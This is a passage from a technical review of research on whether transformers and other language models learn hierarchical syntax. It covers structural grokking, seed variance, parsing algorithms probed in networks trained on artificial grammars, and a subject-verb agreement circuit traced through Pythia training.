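This also changes what the earlier experiments show. McCoy and colleagues' training data fit two rules for forming a question, but the copied sentences in the data make structure useful to learn. Those sentences help a language model learn the hierarchical rule, so its success is not evidence that the architecture alone is biased toward that rule.

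Many of the runs never settled on either rule. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change in its accuracy on the generalization set:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\lvert \mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\rvert,$$

where $T$ is the set of tests. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a TV of 0.6, and a run that stayed at 100% would have a TV of 0. In the question task, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of sentences. Runs that ended in between were usually still swinging, with nothing in their accuracy on familiar sentences to show it. A mixture of center-embedded and other sentences produced more of these unstable runs. Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking itself depends on such a mixture, because a model trained on one kind of sentence learns its rule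 directly, without a gradual shift.

The variety of the sentences mattered separately from their type. With fewer than five different syntax trees among the center-embedded sentences, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to sentence patterns from training. With about 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. But when 99% of the sentences to copy had no center-embedded clause, more variety in the remaining 1% led the models to follow the linear rule more consistently.

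### How much depends on the seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models from 80 random seeds in each setting for 600,000 steps. When 90% of the sentences to copy were center-embedded, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the generalization set, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

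Average accuracy can hide differences between models trained with different random seeds. When the share of center-embedded sentences rose to 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, because some seeds reached between 80% and 100% while others scored near 0%. Even when every sentence to copy was center-embedded, a few seeds still learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they measured the models' loss instead of their accuracy, so it is not caused by scoring answers as either right or wrong.

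For this reason, results from one or two runs are weak evidence on these tasks, whichever rule they favor. Developers of large language models can't afford to train the same model 80 times, so nobody knows whether these models' grammatical generalizations vary similarly from seed to seed. Larger and more varied training data might well reduce this variation.

### Predicting the rule from attention

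If researchers understood why a model learns one rule rather than the other, they should be able to predict which it learned without seeing the generalization set. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for 79 six-layer models that were trained on the question task and differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked for an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the model produces the question, puts more than a fifth of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

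Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 45 of those 59 favored the hierarchical rule on the generalization set, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without one. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model favors, but far from perfectly. This link is somewhat puzzling, because the main auxiliary in familiar questions is always also the first auxiliary, so a head that followed the linear rule would pass the same test.

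The head also seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced its attention with a uniform or average pattern, accuracy on the generalization set changed by less than one percentage point on average. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change, or the head may be a by-product of learning the rule.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. In the training strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched only when the nesting was correct, so a model could judge them by counting alone. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers in the wrong order. Some heads gave distinctive weights to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among two- and three-layer models that had such a head on strings like those in training, 96% mostly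 followed the nesting rule on the test strings. But disrupting attention made many of these models follow the nesting rule more closely, so the heads that predicted the rule were interfering with it.

High accuracy on familiar strings can conceal a shortcut. Among 30 one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. The same models were at least 99% accurate on the familiar strings, even though that rule fails on a quarter of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

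For larger models, these results suggest that an attention head that tracks syntax is some evidence that the model will generalize by syntax, but the head may not produce that generalization. Removing the head and testing the model on familiar sentences may not reveal whether it does. In the bracket experiment, an intervention's effect on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones.

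### Giving a transformer a stack

McCoy and colleagues had to supply the correct tree for every sentence. DuSell and Cotterell gave transformers less help, adding a stack for storing unfinished phrases without specifying what the phrases are. A stack retrieves the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases because the last one to begin is the first to end. In "My raven that doesn't sleep does change", a network could store "my raven", process the relative clause, and then retrieve "my raven" when it reaches the main verb.

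DuSell and Cotterell replaced the attention in one or two layers of a five-layer transformer with a stack that training can adjust gradually. In the better version, the stack simultaneously follows and weights all possible sequences of storing and retrieving, so the network doesn't have to commit to one parse. They stopped training at the usual point, without waiting for structural grokking. They also measured the probability of the whole question, not just its first word.

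| Network | Whole question by the hierarchical rule | Whole question by the linear rule | First word by the hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| One stack layer | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two stack layers | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The ordinary transformer usually chose the right first word, so its first-word score would have made it look mildly hierarchical. But it gave the complete linear question over 20 times as much probability as the complete hierarchical one. The other scores for questions in this literature, including the 90% for structural grokking, also measure only the first word, and DuSell and Cotterell remark that earlier networks typically got the whole question right 0% of the time. A model that moves the correct auxiliary to the front but gets the rest of the sentence wrong has learned at most part of the hierarchical rule.

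The stack helped, but it did not reliably lead to the hierarchical rule. Each figure is an average over only five runs, which varied widely. On a version of the tense task, using one stack layer raised accuracy from 14.5% to 47.6%, but the network still followed the linear rule slightly more often than the hierarchical one. Some added structure makes the hierarchical rule easier to learn, and a transformer can acquire part of it without parse trees, but architecture is again only one of several influences on which rule the network learns.

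### From artificial sentences to natural text

The networks in these experiments learned from artificial grammars with about 70 words. The closest natural equivalent is the speech children hear. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and others trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of such speech. The models learned to predict the text well, but when they formed questions, they followed the linear rule more than the hierarchical one. Qin and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason, which is that people talking to small children probably don't often put a clause between a subject and its verb.

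Simple language may be more useful as a first stage of training. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, recounts Mueller and Linzen's finding that models learn to generalize hierarchically more readily when pretraining begins with speech to children. Training on representations of sentence meaning may also help. DuSell and Cotterell cite work by Yedetore and Najoung Kim in which transformers trained this way generalized hierarchically. The experiments with tree projections suggested the same.

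Language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text go through something like the shift from a linear to a hierarchical rule, as Michaelov and Arnett's Pythia models did. But those models shifted early, and researchers found that one model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training. Structural grokking, by contrast, begins only after accuracy on familiar sentences has stopped improving. Natural text contains sentences on which the nearest-noun rule fails, so that rule increases a model's training loss from the start, and the model doesn't need long training to abandon it.

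The best evidence that syntactic structure arises suddenly in such training, and that the model needs it, comes from a 2024 study of BERT-style models by Angelica Chen and others. They tracked whether individual attention heads came to specialize in particular syntactic relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialization appeared abruptly, in a short stretch of training when the loss also fell steeply. Performance on grammatical tests improved soon afterwards.

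That order of events alone doesn't show that the attention pattern caused the improvement, as Li and colleagues' misleading heads demonstrate. So Chen and colleagues added a penalty during training that discouraged heads from specializing in this way. Models trained with the penalty did not develop normal grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence than disabling a head in a finished model, because the network had all of training to find an equally good alternative and did not. The penalty doesn't isolate syntax perfectly, though, because a model that can't attend from "bark" to "dogs" loses a lexical cue as well as a grammatical one.

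Chen and colleagues also found that briefly suppressing syntactic attention during training improved the final model. They interpret this to mean that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies and crowds them out if it develops unchecked. In natural text, the alternatives to syntactic attention seem to include strategies that a good language model needs, whereas the linear rule in the artificial tasks gave wrong answers on new sentences.

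## Parsing algorithms inside transformers trained on artificial grammars

Researchers who use an artificial grammar write the rules, generate the training text from them, and keep the tree behind every sentence, whereas for natural text they depend on annotators or automatic parsers for the trees. If each rule also has a probability, the grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar, and an exact procedure can calculate how likely each word is in any gap. This gives the best possible prediction for each word, which researchers can't calculate for natural text. The words in an artificial grammar can also be meaningless, so that neither the network nor a probe can rely on which meanings are plausible.

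That procedure is the inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979. A network that predicts such text almost perfectly must produce nearly the same probabilities, but it may compute them differently.

### Building candidates and ruling them out

In the sentence "The complex houses students", "complex" means a group of buildings. Many people first read "the complex houses" as a noun phrase and then get stuck. The following grammar, made up for illustration, allows the same mistake.

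| Symbol | What it can become, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| Sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase (1) |
| Noun phrase | "the" + noun group (0.5), "students" (0.5) |
| Noun group | "complex" (0.4), "houses" (0.4), "complex" + noun group (0.2) |
| Verb phrase | "houses" + noun phrase (0.5), "burned" (0.5) |

The inside pass works upward from the words. For every span from word $i$ to word $j$ and every symbol $A$, it computes the probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ that $A$ produces exactly those words. It does so by trying every rule and every place to split the span:

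$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j).$$

"The complex" is a noun phrase with inside probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. "The complex houses" is also a possible noun phrase, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the algorithm keeps both at this point.

The outside pass works downward from the whole sentence. It computes $\beta(A,i,j)$, the probability of the rest of the sentence if $A$ fills the span. The span can be the right or the left part of a larger constituent, so there are two sums:

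$$\beta(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\Bigl[\sum_{k<i} P(B \to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j) + \sum_{k>j} P(B \to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)\Bigr].$$

| Candidate | Inside | Outside | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the complex" as a noun phrase | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "houses students" as a verb phrase | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| "complex houses" as a noun group | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| "the complex houses" as a noun phrase | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

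If "the complex houses" were the subject, "students" would have to be a verb phrase, which the grammar doesn't allow, so the outside probability is zero. Dividing each product by the probability of the whole sentence, 0.05, gives the probability that the constituent belongs to the tree, which is 1 for the first two and 0 for the others. In a sentence with two complete trees, such as the one about the man with binoculars, the competing constituents would each get a value between 0 and 1.

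The same quantities predict a missing word. If the last word is unknown, "students" completes the sentence with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and "burned" with probability 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, because the other noun phrase is possible again. The algorithm therefore gives "students" 71% and "burned" 29%. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that no prediction method can achieve a lower average loss on masked words in text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Training on masked words therefore rewards a network for approximating the algorithm's output, but it can't directly reward the intermediate steps.

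### Parsing during masked-word prediction

To test whether the steps appear anyway, Zhao and colleagues derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences, and used the grammar to generate text. They trained RoBERTa models of several sizes to predict masked words in that text, then used probes to recover the constituents. They scored the results by F1, which measures agreement with the true tree and which Murty and colleagues also used for tree projections.

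| Source of the tree | F1 |
|---|---|
| Inside-outside algorithm with the true grammar | 81.6 |
| Linear probe, 12-layer network | 71.3 |
| Linear probe, 3-layer network | 70.0 |
| Linear probe, 1-layer network | 63.2 |
| Word vectors before the first layer | below 41 |

The networks add information about the tree that individual words lack. But most of it comes from a single layer, which can hardly build a tree from the bottom up. Many constituent boundaries are probably recognizable from the kinds of words around them.

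A second set of probes tested for something more specific, the probability that the algorithm assigns to a given span being a constituent. In the 12-layer network, the linear probe's output had a correlation of 0.88 with that probability for two-word spans and 0.51 for ten-word spans. A probe with a small hidden layer reached 0.77 on the ten-word spans, but such a probe can do some of the computation itself. When Zhao and colleagues tested their tree probes on arbitrary labels, the one with the hidden layer scored 69% at the last layer, compared with 61% for the linear one.

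Zhao and colleagues had shown that a transformer could run the algorithm using one layer for each span length on the way up and another on the way down, so a 25-word sentence would need about 50 layers. They reduced the attention heads needed per layer from 1,600 to 15, which lowered F1 by about 7 points, but they did not reduce the number of layers. Yet the more flexible probe predicted the probabilities of ten-word spans almost as well from the trained three-layer network as from the 12-layer one (0.75 against 0.77). So the trained networks don't run the algorithm that way. They may compress many steps into one layer, or they may estimate the probabilities from cues that correlate with them.

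### Symbols at the ends of constituents

Grammars derived from the Penn Treebank may be too easy for this purpose. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, report that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters can learn such a grammar, partly because neighboring words usually reveal the phrase they belong to. They designed harder grammars with a vocabulary of three words, seven levels and strings of up to 729 words. Nearly any short stretch of such a string could belong to several constituents. They estimate that a person who knew the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to check one string.

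Standard GPT-2-sized networks learned these grammars well. Given the first 50 words of a new string, they usually continued it grammatically, and their output was too varied to have been memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to recover the symbol above each word at every level of the tree. In the hardest grammar, the probe on a network with a modern position encoding predicted the symbol just below the root with 94% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained network.

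A left-to-right network can't identify a constituent until it reaches the last word. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the vectors at or next to that word were enough to recover the constituent's symbol. In "The complex houses students", the noun phrase would be recorded at "complex" and the verb phrase at "students". To combine them into a sentence, a network working at "students" has to retrieve the noun phrase from "complex", the last word of the neighboring constituent.

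The attention patterns partly fit this account. Attention depended mostly on the distance between words, but when Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average for each distance, the remaining attention was strongest between the ends of adjacent constituents. This resembles dynamic programming, in which an algorithm such as inside-outside solves small problems once, stores the answers and combines them to solve larger ones. Allen-Zhu and Li call the network's method "dynamic programming-like" and explain that they can't identify a particular version, because the same calculation can run in exponentially many orders.

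Their own comparison networks raise a larger doubt. In two of them, attention could not depend on the words. One weighted earlier words only by distance, and the other took fixed, uniform averages over windows of various lengths. The table gives results for the hardest grammar. The middle column shows how far the predictions were from the true probabilities (Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is perfect).

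| Network | Distance from the true probabilities | Symbols just below the root recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 0.0046 | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 0.0004 | 93.5% |
| Attention by distance only | 0.0009 | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform averages | 0.0011 | 93.5% |

The network with uniform averages can't direct its attention to the end of a constituent, but its vectors contained the symbols just as reliably, and it predicted better than ordinary GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that attention by position isn't quite enough, because networks without that restriction predicted best. Still, the results show that a network can have decodable symbols without the attention pattern that is supposed to assemble them.

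BERT-style networks recovered the upper levels of these trees less well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so words around a masked word are usually enough to predict it, so training rarely requires the whole tree.

### Watching the computation develop

Examining a network only after training can't reveal how it came to represent the symbols. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked this process during training, using grammars simple enough that one can calculate what a network should predict at each stage.

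The grammars have three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each symbol can branch into a pair or a triple. It has 2 randomly chosen rules for pairs and 16 for triples, so a quarter of all possible pairs and a quarter of all possible triples are constituents. As a result, many strings look like constituents by accident, as "the complex houses" does when "houses" is a verb. A sentence has 8 to 27 words and can have any of 1,872 tree shapes. The networks learned to predict only the last word, and Parley tested them on sentences built only from triples.

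Their loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. One can express each plateau as the number of equally likely candidates that would give the same loss. These numbers come from Parley's approximate formulas, which are most accurate for large vocabularies.

| What the network uses | Candidates for the last word |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| The two preceding words | about 3.4 |
| The same, knowing that the last constituent has three words | 2 |
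| Two levels of rules | about 1.4 |
| All three levels | about 1.3 |

The first plateau comes from local word statistics. After the words $a$ and $b$, about two of the eight words complete a valid triple, and about two complete a valid pair with $b$ alone. If the network can't tell which kind of constituent it is in, it has to spread its probability over both sets. With vocabulary size $v = 8$ and a fraction $f = 1/4$ of valid combinations, the loss is approximately

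$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21,$$

and $e^{1.21}$ is about 3.4. The second term is the cost of the confusion, slightly reduced because some words fit both ways.

To get past this plateau, a network has to use words further back. If the three words before the last constituent also form a valid triple, the two-word reading is very unlikely. Parley found that the symbol for that earlier triple became decodable just as the loss fell to the second plateau, but the symbol for the triple before that was not yet decodable.

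Higher rules then narrow the choice further. Let $N$ be the number of candidates left at one stage. The number at the next stage is approximately

$$1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m_3 N - 1}{v^3 - 1} = 1 + 7\cdot\frac{16N-1}{511},$$

where $m_3 = 16$ is the number of three-way rules per symbol. The true word always fits. Each of the seven other words would turn the last three words into a different triple, and of the 511 other triples, only $16N - 1$ come from a parent symbol that is still possible. Starting from $N = 2$, this gives 1.4 and then 1.3.

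In both the six-layer and twelve-layer networks, the symbols nearest the root became decodable around the middle layer. Another probe tracked how well the vector at the last position predicted the missing word. At the first plateau, this prediction stopped improving after a few layers, but in fully trained networks it kept improving throughout the second half of the layers. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second as the outside pass.

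The two-part organization seems to be a response to uncertainty about the tree. The best evidence for this is a comparison with networks trained only on sentences with three-way branching. Those networks never have to work out where a constituent ends, and three layers were enough for them, with one level of rules usable after each layer. On trees with varying branching, three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps.

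This isn't a general feature of transformers trained on hierarchical data. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) used grammars with a single tree shape and measured how much each layer's attention depended on the tree. The dependence was highest in the first two layers of left-to-right networks and in the last layer of masked-word networks. Liu's measure differs from Parley's, so the results don't conflict.

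Parley's evidence also fits some other explanations. At this level of ambiguity, a complete sentence nearly always has only one possible tree, so a network could do well by keeping a list of possible constituents without computing the algorithm's probabilities. The final networks had also trained on roughly 33,000 sentences with the all-three-way tree, out of about 268 million, although Parley describes that tree as practically unseen in training because only one sentence in 8,192 has it. Over $10^{16}$ sentences have this tree, so the networks can't have memorized them, but they had many examples of its shape.

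### From nearby words to a grammar

In these grammars, networks can discover the tree by starting with local statistics. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) explain how in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. They trained networks to predict the symbol at the root of the tree from the whole sentence.

If the same parent symbol can produce either "ab" or "cd", both pairs have the same correlations with the root, because the words affect the rest of the tree only through their parent. A learner can therefore group pairs with matching correlations, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat the process with pairs of those symbols up the tree. Neighboring words that don't form a constituent have much weaker correlations when the vocabulary is large. For triples, the learner first has to subtract the correlations that come from valid pairs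 inside them.

Parley and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the rules if the vocabulary is large enough. They also calculated that, with three levels and a fixed degree of ambiguity, the number of sentences it needs grows as the fifth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as many sentences. The required number is still tiny compared with the number of possible sentences. The amount of data that convolutional networks needed, which combine neighboring inputs layer by layer, grew at the predicted rate.

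The evidence for transformers is weaker. The reported comparison covers only grammars with little ambiguity, where the predicted number of training examples grows as the square of the vocabulary size. The transformers matched this prediction, which is indirect evidence of parsing because a network that didn't rebuild the tree should need far more data. However, the proof covers the grouping procedure, not how a network's weights change during training. The labels also give the network information about the root, which next-word training never does.

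Learning doesn't always proceed in stages either. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers to predict every word of sentences from other artificial grammars, including recursive ones. The networks improved on the different parts of each grammar at the same time. Schulz and colleagues point out that networks in the work that found stages predicted only the last word, and they leave reconciling the two findings to later research.

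### Strings that are deeper, not longer

All the successes so far involve trees like those in training. A network that had learned a recursive rule should also handle deeper trees. Schulz and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained on nested parentheses. The model predicted ordinary strings from its grammar almost perfectly.

In one experiment, a transformer trained on an artificial grammar received strings that were lengthened either by adding complete groups side by side, as in "(a)(a)(a)", which kept the depth the same, or by opening one level inside another, which increased it. The strings were chosen so that the correct probabilities for the next symbol were identical in every case. The model's error stayed low as shallow strings got longer but grew as the nesting got deeper. Adding material in front of the strings made little difference, even when it was ungrammatical,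 so the problem was depth rather than length.

Schulz and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 Instant ten arithmetic problems, a test they describe as anecdotal. The model solved all five long chains of operations but only two of the five expressions nested seven deep, although the chains contained more operations. The version of the model that reasons before answering solved all ten.

Deeply nested strings are very rare in the training data, so a network's errors on them add little to its training loss. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that even a two-layer transformer could handle very deep nesting with the right weights, but that training fails to find them. Their experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that near-perfect prediction on text from a grammar is poor evidence that a network has learned the grammar's recursive rule.

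### Attention that looks nothing like a stack

Depth failures show that a network can predict well without having learned the right algorithm. Looking inside the network can also mislead. Earlier work found trained networks that attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, the one a stack would have on top. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that two-layer transformers trained on Dyck languages typically don't show this attention pattern.

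The paper also proves that transformers don't need stack-like attention patterns to predict brackets optimally. For two-layer transformers with a very simple first layer, it derives a condition on attention, called perfect balance, that is necessary and sufficient for the best possible prediction at any length. Stack-like patterns can meet this condition, but so can many that look nothing like a stack. The next closing bracket depends only on the brackets still open, so a network can give completed pairs any amount of attention, provided that their effects don't change the prediction.

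So a researcher who looked for a stack in one attention head and didn't find it couldn't conclude that the network used a shortcut. The "myopic" methods in the title examine components one at a time, whereas balance depends on how the components work together. Training networks towards more balanced attention also improved their performance on longer strings.

By the same reasoning, if many attention patterns can produce the right predictions, a pattern that resembles dynamic programming is only weak evidence that the network relies on dynamic programming. Allen-Zhu and Li's network with uniform averages illustrates this.

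### What counts as implementing an algorithm

If a network implements a parsing algorithm, its vectors should contain the algorithm's intermediate values, its later steps should use those values, and it should give correct answers on trees deeper than those in training. The studies vary widely in how well they demonstrate these three properties.

| Study | Decodable intermediate values | Causal use of them | Correct beyond training depth |
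|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Partly: rough trees, and span probabilities that fade with length | Not shown | Not shown |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Yes: symbols and boundaries | Not shown | Not shown |
| Parley | Yes: symbols, in step with the loss | Not shown | Not shown; depth always three |
| Parley and colleagues | Inferred from the data needed | Not shown | Not shown; same depth throughout |
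| Schulz and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown | No: error grew with depth |
| *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* | Not shown | Partly: changing attention in training changed performance | Longer strings only |

A transformer's fixed number of layers can limit how much nesting it handles. A fair test is therefore whether a network succeeds on sentences nested somewhat more deeply than those it was trained on, and whether networks with more layers, trained on the same sentences, handle deeper nesting. If networks of every size fail one level beyond their training data, they have probably learned a separate response for each depth they saw in training.

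The largest gap in the evidence is whether transformers use the symbols they represent to make predictions, and artificial grammars are well suited to testing this. With activation patching, researchers could replace the vector at the end of a constituent with one from another sentence. If the two constituents have different words but the same symbol, the prediction should hardly change. If the symbols differ, the inside-outside algorithm gives the exact probabilities the network should produce. In the toy grammar, suppose the vector recording that "the complex" could be a noun phrase is replaced with one that rules this out. After "The complex houses", the probability of "students" should then fall from 71% to zero, and that of "burned" should rise to 100%. A network that represented the symbols but predicted from local word statistics would fail this test, even if probes could decode the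 symbols accurately.

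## Circuits for syntax inside language models trained on text

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers have no exact probabilities to compare predictions with, but they have learned more about which activations the predictions depend on. Much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to interventions, carries out a particular behavior, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

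### An agreement circuit

In 2021 Matthew Finlayson and others intervened on neurons in GPT-2 and similar models and found two mechanisms for agreement. Which one the model used depended on the structure of the sentence. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others found agreement circuits with fewer than 250 nodes in two models. The nodes came from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few patterns drawn from a large set. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds. (Qing Yao, the lead author, is not the Yao whose two-layer network matched brackets by counting.)

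Yao and colleagues measured how much a component matters with pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Call the first the base $b$ and the second the source $s$. The agreement gap $G$ is the average log of how much more probable the base's verb is than the source's:

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid b)}{p(\text{are}\mid b)}\right], \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid s)}{p(\text{are}\mid s)}\right].$$

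In the fully trained Pythia-1B these are $+3.48$ and $-3.48$, which makes the correct verb roughly 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The researchers then changed a component $C$ while the model processed the base sentence. To measure necessity, they replaced its activation with an average over many sentences, and to measure sufficiency, they patched in the activation from the source sentence:

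$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

If a component is 100% necessary, removing it makes the model assign equal probability to the verbs. If a component is 100% sufficient, swapping its activation has the same effect as swapping the noun.

Through step 512 of 143,000, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, as Michaelov and Arnett's models did at first. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models got a median of 96.9% of pairs right. A pair counted as right only if both verbs were correct. Accuracy was lower at the end of training (91.7%), and Pythia-1B's remaining errors came from sentences with an attractor.

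The circuit kept changing long after that. The table follows Pythia-1B and shows how many neurons at the subject were enough to reach 50% on both measures, and which attention head had the largest effect on the verb. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero.)

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 |
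| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 |

The neurons changed along with the head. Many that initially affected the verb through layer 15 later affected it through layer 13. In nine of the ten smaller models, the number of neurons fell from several hundred to between 6 and 58, and the leading head changed in six of the ten.

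Yao and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a sparser and more general solution also replaces an earlier one. However, they tested only the final circuit on other constructions, so the early circuit may have been just as general but spread over more neurons.

The final circuit in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one head, and it works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond at the subject. They become active on plural nouns and stay near zero on singular nouns and on words that aren't nouns, so the circuit treats singular as the default.
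2. Head 7 in layer 13 carries this information from the subject to the last word before the verb.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Three favor the correct form, but the other five oppose it, and disabling those five *increases* the agreement gap by about 25%.

Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary. Swapping in its activations from the source sentence changes the gap to $-2.29$, so the circuit is 83% sufficient. The wrong verb is then about ten times as probable as the right one. Intervening on the head and every neuron in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

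The number information also takes up very little of the head's output, a vector with 256 entries. Yao and colleagues searched for a single direction that carries it. Swapping only that direction was 71% sufficient, about the same as swapping the head's entire output (68%), while swapping everything else had almost no effect.

The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. It leaves out a second, weaker head and some neurons at the preposition. It also leaves out the neurons in layer 0, which may be where the model first detects that a noun is plural, but disabling them damaged the model's predictions too broadly to tell.

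### How the head finds the subject

The circuit shows how number information travels from "guards" to the verb. It doesn't explain how the head selects "guards" rather than "doctors", which matters more to the dispute between hierarchical and linear rules.

The ten neurons at the subject can't explain how the model chooses between the two nouns. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "guards" contains nothing about the words that follow. Yao and colleagues also confirmed, using 447 nouns each placed after "The", that these neurons respond to plural nouns generally. If "doctors" activates the same neurons, the choice must come from where the head attends. Attention depends on the match between queries and keys, but the search for a single direction covered only what the head passes on.

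The test sentences therefore have to rule out a positional rule. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Type of sentence | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject missing | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause, object missing | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 78% |
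| Sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 82% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Comment at the start | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Place at the start | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

In the first four types and in all 80 Wikipedia sentences, the subject is the first noun and always the second word. A head that attended to the first noun would pass all of these tests. The relative clauses don't rule out such a head, because the verb after each clause also agrees with the first noun.

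The sentences with an adjective or a comment rule out the possibility that the head simply takes the number from the second word. The sentences that begin with a place put another noun before the subject, as do two of the six comments ("In fact" and "For context"). "Office" is the same in both sentences of a pair, so a head that took the number from it would have carried the same information in both, and sufficiency would have been close to zero. The head therefore doesn't just use the first noun. But every noun before the subject was singular, and none referred to a person. A head that attended to the first noun for a person would still pass, as would one that attended to both "office" and "guards", because singular nouns leave the plural-detecting neurons inactive. "At the offices, the guard near the doctor" would be a harder test.

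Late in training, the head also gets number information from the preposition, about half as much as from the subject. "Near" has no grammatical number, so an earlier part of the network must have copied that information there from "guards". The copy might record that a plural noun phrase has begun and is still incomplete, which would be something like a constituent, or it might simply repeat information from the adjacent word.

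The head seems to get almost nothing from "doctors", but "doctors" was plural in both sentences of the pair, so swapping activations there couldn't show whether the head uses its number. A follow-up could test this with pairs that differ only in the attractor, such as "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors". If the attractor's number reaches the verb through the same head, attraction errors come from the agreement circuit itself. If it reaches the verb by another route, there is a separate shortcut that researchers could disable.

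An even better test would adapt Linzen and colleagues' pair about the toys and the boy, comparing "The guards near the doctor" with "The guards that the doctor". If head 7 switched from "guards" in the first to "doctor" in the second, it could not be following either the first noun or the nearest one. The models that von der Malsburg and Padó tested mostly got both kinds of sentence right, so something in such models can distinguish them. Yao and colleagues tested only the verb after a relative clause, not the verb inside it.

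The circuit failed with adverbs, although the model handled "The guard near the doctors often" well, with a gap of 3.70. Swapping the circuit's activations only reduced the gap to 0.56, so other components must do much of the computation there. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons before the verb work only directly after a noun phrase. Pythia-1B seems to use partly different components for sentences with and without the adverb, though a linguist would state one agreement rule for both.

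### Fillers and gaps

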